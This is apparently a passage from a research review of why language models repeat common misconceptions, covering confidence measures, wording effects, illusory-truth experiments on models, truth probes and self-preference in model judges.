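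Researchers can control the balance of truth and error by training small models from scratch. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, used 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the training text, the errors were random. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. Krestnikov then measured

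share of the correct solution = P(correct) / [P(correct) + total P of all possible wrong solutions]

A model that matched the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. The largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, scored 59.0% with random errors and 48.8% with consistent errors. The second score fell slightly below 50% because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. So the model did somewhat better than frequency matching when the errors were random, but not when they followed a rule.

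Popular misconceptions are more like the consistent errors, because nearly everyone who repeats the mirror superstition says seven years. If Krestnikov's result extends to them, the training objective alone won't favour the truth over an equally common misconception, and any preference for the truth will have to come from text that debunks the misconception. That is a big extrapolation from small mathematics models, though, and even there the result didn't hold for one false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in a solution. The correct version kept a small advantage in that case, at 55.6%.

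Even text that identifies a claim as false may not always help. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes further training on documents that asserted false claims but opened with a notice that the claims were false. This training could still increase a model's belief in the claims, and the notices clearly weakened the effect only when the claims were egregious. A real debunking should work better than these notices because it gives reasons, usually states the truth, and doesn't go on to support the myth.

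The debunking explanation is plausible but untested. A direct test would vary how much of the training text debunks a popular myth while keeping everything else the same. *Layer of Truth* (2025) sets out a similar design that varies the share of false statements in further training from 10% to 100%, but it uses invented alternatives to known facts rather than popular myths. Koopman and Zuccon leave a direct test to future work and suggest OLMo 2, whose training data is public, as a starting point.

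### Wrong answers that a model keeps repeating

A model can accept a myth without being sure of it. One way to test its confidence is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answer varies. When asked repeatedly for one person's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates.

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested two recent models on 99 trivia questions. DeepSeek Flash got nine questions wrong, and for four of them it gave the same wrong answer in all three additional attempts. Claude Sonnet 5 did the same for two of its eight errors. One of the repeated errors was about the origin of the ambulance.

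Meyer and colleagues call these errors shared misconceptions, but "shared" here means that one model repeated them across its own attempts. They didn't check whether people commonly make the same mistakes. Three attempts are also a weak test of consistency, since a model that gives an answer 80% of the time will repeat it in all three about half the time.

The models' stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than their consistency did. Its AUROC was 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Claude, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement across attempts. DeepSeek made only nine errors and repeated four of them on every attempt, but it stated lower confidence in those four than in most of its right answers. Even if they were responsible for the whole shortfall from a perfect AUROC of 1, their stated confidence was on average lower than that of about 90% of the right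 answers.

A larger study, *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), had models attempt each question 15 times and looked for errors where all 15 answers had the same meaning as the model's first-choice answer. It compared Llama and Qwen models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but they made about as many repeated errors as smaller models, or slightly more. Repeated errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

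Common measures of confidence did much worse at detecting them. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the AUROCs were:

| Measure | Errors that varied | Errors that repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Variation in meaning across attempts | 0.88 | 0.46 |

The last result is almost true by definition, because a repeated error shows no variation. The fall in the other two measures is more informative, because it means the model's probabilities also made these errors look more like right answers.

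However, a model can repeat an answer 15 times without being nearly certain of it. Tan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely answers even more likely. Suppose a model assigns one answer a probability of 0.8 and the only alternative 0.2. At this temperature, it would give the first answer 94% of the time, and all 15 attempts would agree about 40% of the time.

If these errors came from misconceptions that are widespread in training text, different models should share many of them, because their training datasets have much in common. But when Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error in every attempt, the larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake only 9.6% of the time. This suggests that most repeated errors are peculiar to one model. However, the larger model may have known more of the answers, and Tan and colleagues didn't test the cause. Their questions also came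 from ordinary trivia and science tests, which, unlike TruthfulQA, don't target popular misconceptions.

### Wrong answers that survive rewording

A model may give the same wrong answer every time it sees a question, but answer correctly when the question is reworded. To test for this, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reworded each question in up to 30 ways and varied the instructions and the temperature. They call an error a semantic illusion if any of these changes produces the right answer. If the model is wrong every time and never expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation.

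The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. Similarly, a model may have the right information but fail to use it when a question is worded a particular way.

Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions. They first used only instructions that asked for an answer, then added one that invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The share of errors in each category was:

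| Type of error | Instructions to answer only | With the invitation added |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Never right, but expressed doubt at least once | 2% | 32% |

Most errors disappeared under at least one rewording, so the models could give the right answer. Most of the others were less firm than they seemed, because the model expressed doubt when allowed to. But a single expression of doubt was enough to remove an error from the confabulation category, so the fall from 36% to 4% doesn't mean that the models usually said they didn't know.

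The remaining 4% are the best candidates for errors that a model makes with unwarranted confidence. They were also the hardest to catch. Seven uncertainty-based detection methods missed half of them on average, compared with 36% of the semantic illusions. But a confabulation doesn't have to be the same wrong answer each time, and Kim and colleagues didn't measure how common these answers are in human text. Some may be popular misconceptions, and others may be inventions that the model states confidently.

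## Do wording and repetition change what a model takes to be true?

Rewording a question can turn a model's wrong answer into a right one. Spelling the answer differently, adding an instruction, or repeating a claim in the prompt can also change a model's confidence, even when the question and answer keep the same meaning.

### Wordings that compete for probability

Suppose someone asks a model for the largest city in the United States. The model puts 60% on New York, split between "New York" (35%) and "NYC" (25%), and 40% on "Chicago", which has only one usual spelling. A program that picks the most probable string will choose Chicago, although the model gives New York the higher total probability.

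Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. They studied multiple-choice tests in which researchers score each option by the probability of its text. Asked which North American nation has the most people, GPT-3 correctly gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". If the right option reads "U.S. of A." instead, GPT-3 gives the higher probability to "Canada", which is a much more common string.

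A model assigns a higher probability to a common wording than to a rare one with the same meaning. But famous people and places often have more names than obscure ones, so the probability of any one name may understate the model's confidence in some very familiar answers.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this competition can change the result of a multiple-choice question only if the total probability of all unlisted strings is at least as large as the gap between the top two options. Suppose the options are "New York" and "Chicago". If the unlisted "NYC" has 25% and the gap is 5 points, competition can decide the answer. If "New York" had 70% and "Chicago" 20%, the remaining 10% could not close the gap.

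Holtzman and colleagues' correction divides out how common an answer is in general:

score = P(answer after the question) / P(answer after a generic phrase such as "the answer is:")

In one example, a man wants to submerge himself in water, and the options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.002 after the question and 0.00001 after the generic phrase, while "puddle" has 0.004 and 0.0001. "Puddle" is more probable after the question, but "whirlpool bath" is 200 times as likely after the question as after the generic phrase, and "puddle" only 40 times, so the corrected score favours "whirlpool bath".

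The correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on a test of common sense. But accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3% on an easy set of school science questions. One possible reason is that an answer's frequency is sometimes evidence of whether it is right, and the correction removes that evidence.

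### How far confidence moves with the wording

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten measures of confidence on 11 models. They wrote ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and compared confidence when the model's answer kept the same meaning. They also drew ten answers to each question under one prompt and had GPT-4o group them by meaning. A good measure should give similar scores to answers that share a meaning and different scores to those that differ in meaning.

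These are the results for five of the measures on a set of science questions, averaged over the models and converted to percentage points. Variation is the average standard deviation of the scores.

| Measure | Variation across prompts | Variation across wordings of one answer | Extra difference when the meaning changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 6 | 8 | 17 |
| P(True) | 5 | 3 | 18 |
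| SAPLMA | 11 | 8 | 21 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| P(IK) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

SAPLMA and P(IK) are small classifiers that use a model's internal representations. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", uses the representations at the end of the question to estimate whether the model will answer correctly. SAPLMA uses those at the end of the answer. SAPLMA was the least steady measure when the prompt changed. P(IK) was the steadiest across answers, but only because it doesn't take the answer into account.

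This kind of steadiness doesn't help decide which answer is right when the model and the user disagree, because P(IK) gives both answers the same score and stated confidence barely separates them. Sequence likelihood and P(True) shift more when the meaning changes, but they also shift more in response to changes that shouldn't matter. The last column counts movement in either direction, so a large number doesn't show that the right answer gets the higher score.

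Some of the steadiness also comes from the scores being closer together. Platt scaling, a standard correction for miscalibrated scores, stretches or squeezes them without improving their ranking. When Xia and colleagues applied it to sequence likelihood, variation across prompts fell from 6 points to 1, but the response to a change of meaning also fell, from 17 points to 4, and the AUROC stayed at 0.68.

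The 6-point variation in Xia and colleagues' study looks small beside the roughly fivefold rise in token probability that Kim and Kang found when they changed the prompt, mostly because the two studies used different kinds of prompts. Xia and colleagues' instructions all asked only for a brief answer, whereas Kim and Kang compared a bare question with a prompt that asked for a best guess and a probability.

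Kim and Kang found that going from the bare question to the full prompt shifted the gap in expected calibration error (ECE) between stated confidence and token probability by 0.287 on average, about as much as the original gap of 0.304. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set, the change reversed which measure was better calibrated. When the starting prompt already asked for a short guess, the shift was only 0.113. Moving the label "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the reply had little effect. The choice of formula for estimating ECE also had little effect, changing the gap by at most 0.027.

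Surface form competition may be part of the reason. A chat model given only the question might begin with a full sentence, such as "The largest city is", which takes probability from the name alone. An instruction to give only a short answer removes most of that competition. But the instruction also changed the ranking of the answers, so it did more than raise all the scores together.

These shifts are a practical problem for a model that keeps its answer whenever its confidence exceeds a threshold. In Kim and Kang's study, average confidence was far below 0.5 after the bare question and well above 0.5 after the full prompt, so a model with a threshold of 0.5 would keep the average answer only after the full prompt. A user's objection also changes the text that comes before the answer, so a threshold that works for first answers may not work after a challenge. Kim and Kang recommend setting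 the threshold in the context where the model will use it.

Stated confidence can also depend on spelling. For trivia questions, Kim and Kang inserted a correct answer into the model's reply and had the model write only the probability that the answer was right. The model gave the dataset's main form of the answer 11.4 points more confidence than the first alternative form, although the dataset counts both as correct. The main form was also more typical, matching the model's own correct answer 77% of the time, compared with 18% for the alternative.

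By comparison, the main form of the right answer received only 5.6 points more confidence than a plausible wrong answer taken from another model, and in 22% of these pairs the wrong answer received more. The comparison with wrong answers covered more sets of questions, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but an unusual spelling seems able to lower confidence in a right answer at least as much as replacing it with a wrong one.

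This is good evidence that familiar wording raises stated confidence, since the fact doesn't change. But some alternative forms may be odd or ambiguous, which would make a little less confidence reasonable. The models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, though Kim and Kang found the same kind of shift when they repeated their main comparison of prompts on models with up to 72 billion.

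### Illusory truth experiments on models

People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before. Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues tested this in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) on 1,000 people and 1,000 simulated participants, each a separate run of GPT-3. They wrote 100 new statements, for example that the Philippines has a tricameral legislature. Each participant rated 32 statements for truth, interest, importance or sentiment (how sad or cheerful the statement was), then rated a second set of 32, half of them repeated from the first.

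Seeing a statement earlier raised its truth rating when the first rating was about something other than truth. On a scale from 1 to 6, a statement that would otherwise have scored 3.5 gained 0.54 points in GPT-3 and 0.26 in people. The effect was larger for less believable statements. According to the fitted line, GPT-3's rating rose by 0.81 points for a statement it would otherwise have rated 2, and by 0.27 for one it would have rated 5. Ratings of interest, importance and sentiment did not rise significantly in either GPT-3 or people.

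The truth effect disappeared in both people and GPT-3 when the first rating had also been about truth. In people, this agrees with other evidence that judging a statement's truth when first seeing it protects against the effect later. A simpler explanation for GPT-3's result is that the model could copy its earlier truth ratings, which Griffin and colleagues had to include in the second prompt because it retained nothing between prompts.

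Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, used the same statements with four newer but small models. They told each model to act as a social media user and showed it five feeds of four posts each, with one statement appearing in every feed. The model could comment on a post, reshare it or ignore it. It then rated that statement and three new ones on a scale from 1 to 7. Repetition changed the average ratings as follows:

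| Rating | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | +0.98 | +1.01 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Importance | +0.61 | +1.18 | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| Sentiment | +0.70 | +0.38 | −0.32 | −0.08 |
| Interest | +0.08 | +0.53 | −0.11 | −0.26 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows a genuine illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose most. They attribute Qwen's results to mere exposure, a general tendency to rate familiar things higher. The change in GPT-5 nano's truth ratings was not statistically significant.

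The difference between Gemma and Qwen is less clear than these labels suggest, because repetition also raised Gemma's ratings of sentiment and importance a good deal. In a separate analysis of statements that would otherwise score at the midpoint of the scale, repetition raised Gemma's importance ratings by 0.88 points and its truth ratings by 0.87. Whether the effect is specific to truth therefore depends on the analysis, even for Gemma, which seemed to show that specificity most clearly.

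The surrounding posts also affected the ratings. Differences between feeds accounted for about 25% of the variation, whereas repetition, the choice of model and the type of rating together accounted for only 6%. Bouleimen and colleagues also cite conflicting results on larger models. One study found that GPT-4o resisted repeated false information, while another found a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion. But discussion adds arguments as well as repetition, so the second study doesn't isolate the effect of repetition.

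*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists familiarity and fluency among its categories of bias, but it doesn't test illusory truth because its experiments don't repeat any statements. It tests the group of biases that includes illusory truth by swapping the order of two options. The choice depended on the order in 30% of cases for GPT-4o mini and 66% for Qwen2.5 72B. These results show that presentation can influence a model's choice, but they don't measure the effect of familiarity.

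### A feeling of ease or a piece of evidence?

In people, repetition works partly by making a statement easier to process. The nearest equivalent in a model is that text already in the prompt becomes easier to predict when it appears again, because the model can copy it. Neither Griffin and colleagues nor Bouleimen and colleagues measured this effect, so nobody knows whether it caused the higher truth ratings. They also didn't test an equivalent of coloured print, which experiments with people have used to make a statement easier to read without repeating it.

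Another explanation is that the model treats the earlier text as information. A post that appears in all five feeds is probably important to somebody, and it is less interesting the fifth time. This could explain Qwen's higher importance ratings and GPT-5 nano's lower interest ratings without anything like a feeling of familiarity. The model was also told to act as a social media user, so it may have been imitating how people respond to repetition.

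Models treat claims in the prompt partly as evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* reports that models followed false claims from sources other than the user, and did so more often when the source seemed credible. Claims presented as the official result of a lookup tool had a particularly strong effect. But an unsupported claim had more effect coming from the user than from a neutral third party, so credibility isn't the only influence.

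Repetition should count as evidence only if each occurrence adds something new. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether models make this distinction. They gave 13 open models two conflicting tables about an invented person, place or product, so the models could not have learned the answer in training. They attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much the sources changed the probability of each answer.

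The models' preferences between sources were mostly sensible. Overall, they ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media accounts last. All 13 models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. But repeating information from the less credible source could reverse the preference. Schuster and colleagues distinguished this repetition from support by a majority of sources, which would be a better reason for a model to change its preference. Further training reduced the bias towards repeated claims by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences between sources.

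The results for models therefore resemble those for people more than the likely causes do. People often believe a repeated claim after forgetting where they came across it. A model given a repeated claim in its prompt can still access every copy, along with any source the prompt names, so it could in principle detect that the copies add no evidence.

Repetition in training differs from repetition in text the model can still read, because a model answering from its training no longer has the original documents and can't check which were copies. It is like a person who has forgotten the source. Griffin and colleagues considered exposing GPT-3 to their statements through further training, but decided that this would be more like learning facts at school than like the classic experiment. Their results, and those from the simulated feeds, involve claims the model can still read, so they don't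 show how firmly it would hold a claim repeated many times in its training data.

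## Is a model's stated confidence only a readout of token probability?

A model could produce its stated confidence just by reporting how probable its answer's tokens were. Stated confidence would then resemble the feeling of ease that sways people, and common wordings and common mistakes would raise it directly. Researchers can test this in open models by examining and changing the internal signals behind the stated confidence.

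Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) ran such tests in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B. The model first answered trivia questions. The researchers then showed it each question with its own answer and had it choose one of ten confidence ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without reasoning first. It got 77.4% of the questions right, and its ratings separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well (AUROC 0.71).

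### When the model works out its confidence

Kumaran and colleagues compared two hypotheses about when a model computes its confidence. The "just-in-time" hypothesis is that the model does this only when it has to state its confidence, by looking back at the question and answer. The "cached retrieval" hypothesis is that the model has already assessed the answer by the time it finishes processing it, and retrieves the stored result when asked.

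A language model processes text through a stack of layers (62 in Gemma), and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A token's activations can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones, which makes it possible to tell the two hypotheses apart. In this experiment, a line break came between the answer and the request for a rating. A confidence signal at the line break must therefore have formed before the model processed the request.

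The researchers took 25 answers that the model rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it rated "No chance", all of them correct. They subtracted the average activations for the "No chance" answers from those for the "Almost certain" answers. They then used a technique called activation steering, which here meant adding this difference to the model's activations at the line break, or subtracting it from them. Adding it raised the model's stated confidence in other answers, and subtracting it lowered that confidence. Doing the same one token later had no effect.

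In a patching experiment, researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an uninformative average, and the model's confidence fell to the lowest rating. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone, in a single layer, recovered about 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring them one token later recovered none.

To test whether the line-break activations carry only the content of the answer, which the model could assess later, the researchers swapped these activations between questions. Replacing a confident answer's activations with those of an unconfident one lowered its confidence rating, and the reverse swap raised the rating. Swaps between answers with similar ratings had less effect, so the activations must carry information about confidence itself.

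The researchers also stopped the final token of the prompt, where the model produces its rating, from drawing on particular earlier tokens. Cutting it off from the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than cutting it off from an irrelevant token. Cutting it off from the line break changed about 21%. The line break result appeared only with a short prompt, perhaps because in a longer one the information can reach the final token by other routes.

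Together, these experiments are good evidence for cached retrieval, though the partial recovery in the patching experiment suggests that the line break isn't the only place where the model stores its confidence. The results were similar in Qwen 2.5 7B and mostly similar in Magistral Small, a reasoning model, where information about confidence was also spread through the written reasoning. Kumaran and colleagues' conclusion that models assess their answers automatically is less certain, because the prompt began with a statement that the model would see an answer it had given earlier, which hints that an evaluation is coming.

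### How much token probability explains

A model could store a readout of token probability as easily as a more considered judgment, so the timing doesn't show what the confidence consists of. To find out, Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma's ratings with the log probabilities of the tokens in its answers. The average log probability explained only 4.9% of the variance in the confidence Gemma stated in the same run, and 8.4% when Gemma rated the answer in a separate prompt.

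Six measures, including the lowest and highest token log probabilities and those of the first and last tokens, together explained 10.0% of the variance in those separate ratings. The lowest log probability alone explained just as much. Adding the activations at the line break explained a further 38% of the variance.

Steering also had no effect on stated confidence when applied at the token just before the answer, where the model produces the probabilities for the answer's first token. If confidence were a direct readout of those probabilities, steering there should have changed it. A pure readout therefore seems very unlikely, at least in this model.

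But the 4.9% figure probably understates the connection. Gemma's ratings of the same answers in the two runs correlated at only 0.63, so some of the variation is noise or depends on the prompt. If 63% of the variance is stable, the six measures explain about 16% of the stable part.

Stated confidence could also correlate less with token probability because different wordings of the same answer split its probability. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions that models answered with a number. Across four models, stated confidence still correlated with the probability of the chosen option at only about 0.3 to 0.4, which corresponds to about 9% to 16% of the variance.

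The 38% figure may partly reflect bias, because the rating is computed from the activations and anything that influences it could show up in them. Even with this extra information, Gemma's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well than average log probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75.

### Familiarity without token probability

Kumaran and colleagues interpret stated confidence as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, rather than a readout of how fluently the model produced it. The evidence supports this if fluency means the answer's token probability. But they didn't measure familiarity, so the evidence doesn't rule it out as a driver of stated confidence.

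An answer may seem to fit a question because the training text often mentions the two together. Suppose a model's stated confidence depended entirely on how often a film and a director appear in the same article, and that this frequency had a correlation of 0.22 with token probability, about what Ni and colleagues found for wrong answers from some Qwen models. Token probability would then explain about 5% of the variance in stated confidence, almost exactly the share it explains in Gemma, even though familiarity alone determined stated confidence.

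In Rom and Unkelbach's theory, repetition can make a statement seem true to people by linking its parts in memory, even though it adds no evidence. A model that evaluates how well an answer fits a question could make the same mistake. Kumaran and colleagues themselves note that a separate evaluation can be biased, as when people become too confident in an option because they chose it.

There is some evidence that stated confidence responds to familiar form. The small models in Kim and Kang's study were less confident in correct answers that appeared in a less typical form. A direct test of familiarity would add counts of joint mentions to the Gemma analysis and check whether they predict stated confidence among wrong answers.

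### Learning to sound confident

Apart from truth or familiarity, a model's stated confidence could depend on the many examples of people expressing confidence in its training text, which it might imitate whatever the question. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, developed a method called TracVC to look for this.

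For each of 4,817 questions, researchers searched a model's training data for two sets of ten texts. The texts in the content set shared words with the question and the model's answer. The texts in the confidence set shared words with the request for a probability and the number the model gave.

They then estimated each text's influence from its gradient, which describes how training would adjust the model to make that text more probable. If a training text and the model's exchange with the user call for similar adjustments, training on the text should have made the exchange more likely. Finally, they compared every content text with every confidence text and divided the content texts' wins by their losses:

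| Model | Ratio of wins to losses | Comparisons won by content texts |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 1.16 | 54% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.42 | 59% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.78 | 44% |

Xia and colleagues conclude that OLMo 2 13B may have learned to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. This is plausible and would help explain why models report high confidence about almost everything. But the differences are modest, and comparing one larger model with two smaller ones can't establish an effect of size.

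A more serious problem is that they calculated influence on the whole exchange, including the question and answer, rather than on the confidence number alone. When they removed the number, the ratios hardly changed, at 1.17, 1.41 and 0.75. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but a measure that barely changes without the number can't explain much about why the model gave that number.

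Even a high ratio wouldn't show that a model's confidence depends on whether its answer is true. A training text that repeats a common mistake shares words with the mistaken answer, so it would count as relevant content. TracVC may help distinguish imitation of confident language from dependence on the subject matter, but it can't show whether that dependence reflects evidence or familiarity.

### Higher confidence in fabrications

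*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) reports that four small open models usually stated more confidence in a wrong answer than in a right one (the AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.28 to 0.36). If the models were assessing their answers, they should have been less sure of the ones they made up.

This probably depends heavily on the questions. Half of their 200 questions had no right answer, because they asked about things like nonexistent people, fictional diseases and future events. Koriat's experiments showed that a set of misleading questions can reverse the link between confidence and accuracy in people. On ordinary trivia, stated confidence was a useful guide to accuracy for Gemma and for the two much newer models that Meyer and colleagues tested.

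The scoring may also have contributed, because declining to answer counted as correct when a question had no answer. If Mason and Anand used this scoring for their confidence results, a model that declined such a question and reported low confidence would be scored as correct with low confidence, which would lower the AUROC even though the response was appropriate.

Mason and Anand suggest that training for coherent text teaches models to sound confident, and that fabrications are easy to write fluently. They didn't test this explanation, but one of their other results fits it. They also measured token entropy, which is low when the model puts most of the probability on one next token and high when it spreads it widely. Low entropy generally indicated a correct answer, with an AUROC of 0.757.

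For citations, the pattern reversed, and models had lower entropy when they invented a reference than when they gave a real one. An invented reference can use a common surname and a recent year, which are easy to predict, while a real one requires particular details. Because falsehoods can be easier for a model to produce than the truth, stated confidence could be useful when it differs from token probability, provided it draws on better information.

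### Using confidence to decide whether to answer

A bias in confidence matters more if models act on their confidence. In their multiple-choice study, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models do so by letting them decline to answer. GPT-4o first had to answer all 1,000 factual questions and got 63.7% right. When it could decline, it did so 56.6% of the time.

The probability GPT-4o assigned to its chosen answer in the first round, after a standard correction for miscalibration, was by far the best predictor of whether it would later decline to answer. Its effect was about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or the other features tested. At a confidence of about 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline.

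The researchers then used steering to change confidence in Gemma 3 27B. Raising its confidence made the model answer more often without giving it more knowledge. It declined to answer 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% when they lowered its confidence as far as they tried, and 7.0% when they raised it. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with lowered confidence and 53.7% with raised confidence.

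This is weaker evidence of causation than it seems. The researchers found the steering direction by contrasting questions by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of declining. Steering along it may therefore have changed the model's tendency to decline directly, rather than by changing its confidence. They attribute about two-thirds of the effect to a shift in confidence, but their measure of that shift includes the probability of declining, which is nearly the same as the outcome.

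In a final experiment, the researchers told the models to decline whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. Higher thresholds led to more refusals, but GPT-4o followed the instruction only loosely. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any lower threshold, but at a threshold of about 46% it was already as likely to decline as to answer. Telling a model to answer only above a certain confidence may not make it apply that threshold accurately.

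In all four models, stated confidence also helped predict when the model would decline to answer, even after the researchers accounted for the probability of the chosen option. Yet stated confidence was worse than that probability at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. So the models' decisions seem to depend partly on a less accurate signal, and if familiarity biases that signal, it could bias the decisions too. The experiments didn't test when models give up an answer after a user objects, which is a different decision from declining to answer.

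### Separating truth from likely text

A model could do better if it represented whether a statement is true separately from how likely the text is. Researchers look for such a representation with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that they train on a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

P(statement is true) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

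The x values are activations, the w values are weights, b is a constant and σ is the logistic function. One way to choose the weights is to subtract the average activations of false statements from those of true ones. If true statements averaged (3, 1) and false ones (1, 1), the weights would be (2, 0), and the probe would use only the first activation.

A probe can succeed for the wrong reason. If the true statements in its training data are also more probable as text, it may learn to detect probable text. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tackled this problem in Llama 2 models, which are now old, by including statements with the word "not". For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, truth and text probability were related as follows:

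| Type of statement | Correlation between truth and log probability |
|---|---|
| A city is in a country | +0.85 |
| A city is not in a country | −0.63 |
| A Spanish word means an English word | +0.95 |
| A Spanish word does not mean an English word | −0.89 |

The negative correlations arise because the model still assigns a high probability to the associated word after "not". It gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in", although that makes the statement false. A probe that detected only probable text would therefore tend to get the negated statements wrong.

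As a further control, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on passages that made no factual claims and ended in either the most likely or the hundredth most likely next token, according to an earlier model. These probes did well on some sets of statements where truth and probability were correlated, but did worse than chance on others, especially where the two diverged. By contrast, probes trained only on statements comparing the size of two numbers were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish translations. This is good evidence that the models represented something about truth beyond the likelihood of the text.

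They also tested whether these representations affect what the model does. They took the direction in activation space that separated true statements about cities from false ones, and shifted the activations of Spanish translations along it. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treated false statements like true ones, the shift scored 0.81 in the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.68 for the direction from the likely-text control. When they tried to make true statements seem false instead, the scores were 0.95 and 0.27, respectively.

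The control had a surprisingly large effect in one direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because true translations are nearly always more probable as text than false ones, but they don't fully explain the effect. Text probability may still influence whether a model labels a statement true, even when the model also represents truth.

### Truth or common belief?

Negated statements distinguish truth from probable text, but not from common belief. "The city of Paris is not in France" contains a likely sequence of words, but hardly anyone believes it, so a probe that detected what people generally believe would pass all of these tests. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge this limitation, which arises because they used only simple, uncontroversial statements.

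Later work hasn't removed the ambiguity. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements also worked on logically more complex ones and on question answering, though the results were consistent only in more capable models. But it concludes that the probes probably capture an overlap between objective facts and widely accepted beliefs.

Probes may also respond to superficial features. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, describe an earlier probe whose output correlated with sentence length and word frequency. In their own tests on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, unrelated text before a statement often changed how a probe classified it. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) examines whether probes still separate true from false statements after changes that keep the meaning but make the text less like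 the training data. It concludes in its subtitle that representations of truthfulness "rely on superficial resemblance".

That would be a subtler effect of familiarity than treating common statements as true. A model might distinguish true statements from false ones well when their form is familiar and poorly when it isn't. It could then fail to identify a user's correction as true if the correction was worded unusually.

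In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested 16 open models and also found that standard probes didn't yield a truth direction that carried over reliably to other kinds of statement. In some settings, the probes did worse than simply asking the model. They also have to classify every statement as true or false, including ones about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

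Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used a probe with a third category and found a separate signal for statements that are neither true nor false. They interpret it as a sign that the model's knowledge supports neither verdict. But these statements use invented names, so the signal may partly reflect how unfamiliar the words are. Testing the probe on real but obscure places would help separate the two explanations, if the model had seen their names in training without learning where they are.

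Popular misconceptions would be a better test of whether probes follow truth or common belief. The test would need careful design, since classifiers that Namjoo and colleagues trained on TruthfulQA learned to favour answers that sounded like debunkings. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that researchers label statements according to human knowledge, which may differ from what the model has learned. If a model has learned a misconception as fact, a probe that perfectly detected what the model treats as true would still classify the misconception as true.

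## Do models favour answers that are easy for them to predict, including their own?

A model that represents truth separately from likely text might still prefer answers that are easy for it to predict. Its own answers usually are, so this preference could bias it towards them in a dispute.

A model's own answers are easy for it to predict because it wrote them by drawing from its own probabilities. Suppose that at each step it gives three candidate words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Text drawn from these probabilities has an average perplexity of about 2.5 for the model. A writer who used the same words in proportions of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 would produce text with a perplexity of about 6.0. But another writer's text can be even more predictable to the model than its own. If the writer always chose the most probable word, the perplexity would be about 1.7.

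Suppose a model has given one answer, a user proposes another, and the model compares the two. If the model rates answers higher when they are easier for it to predict, its own answer starts with an advantage unrelated to the evidence.

Most research on this question looks at models that developers use as judges to grade or compare answers. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others.

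### Judges and predictable text

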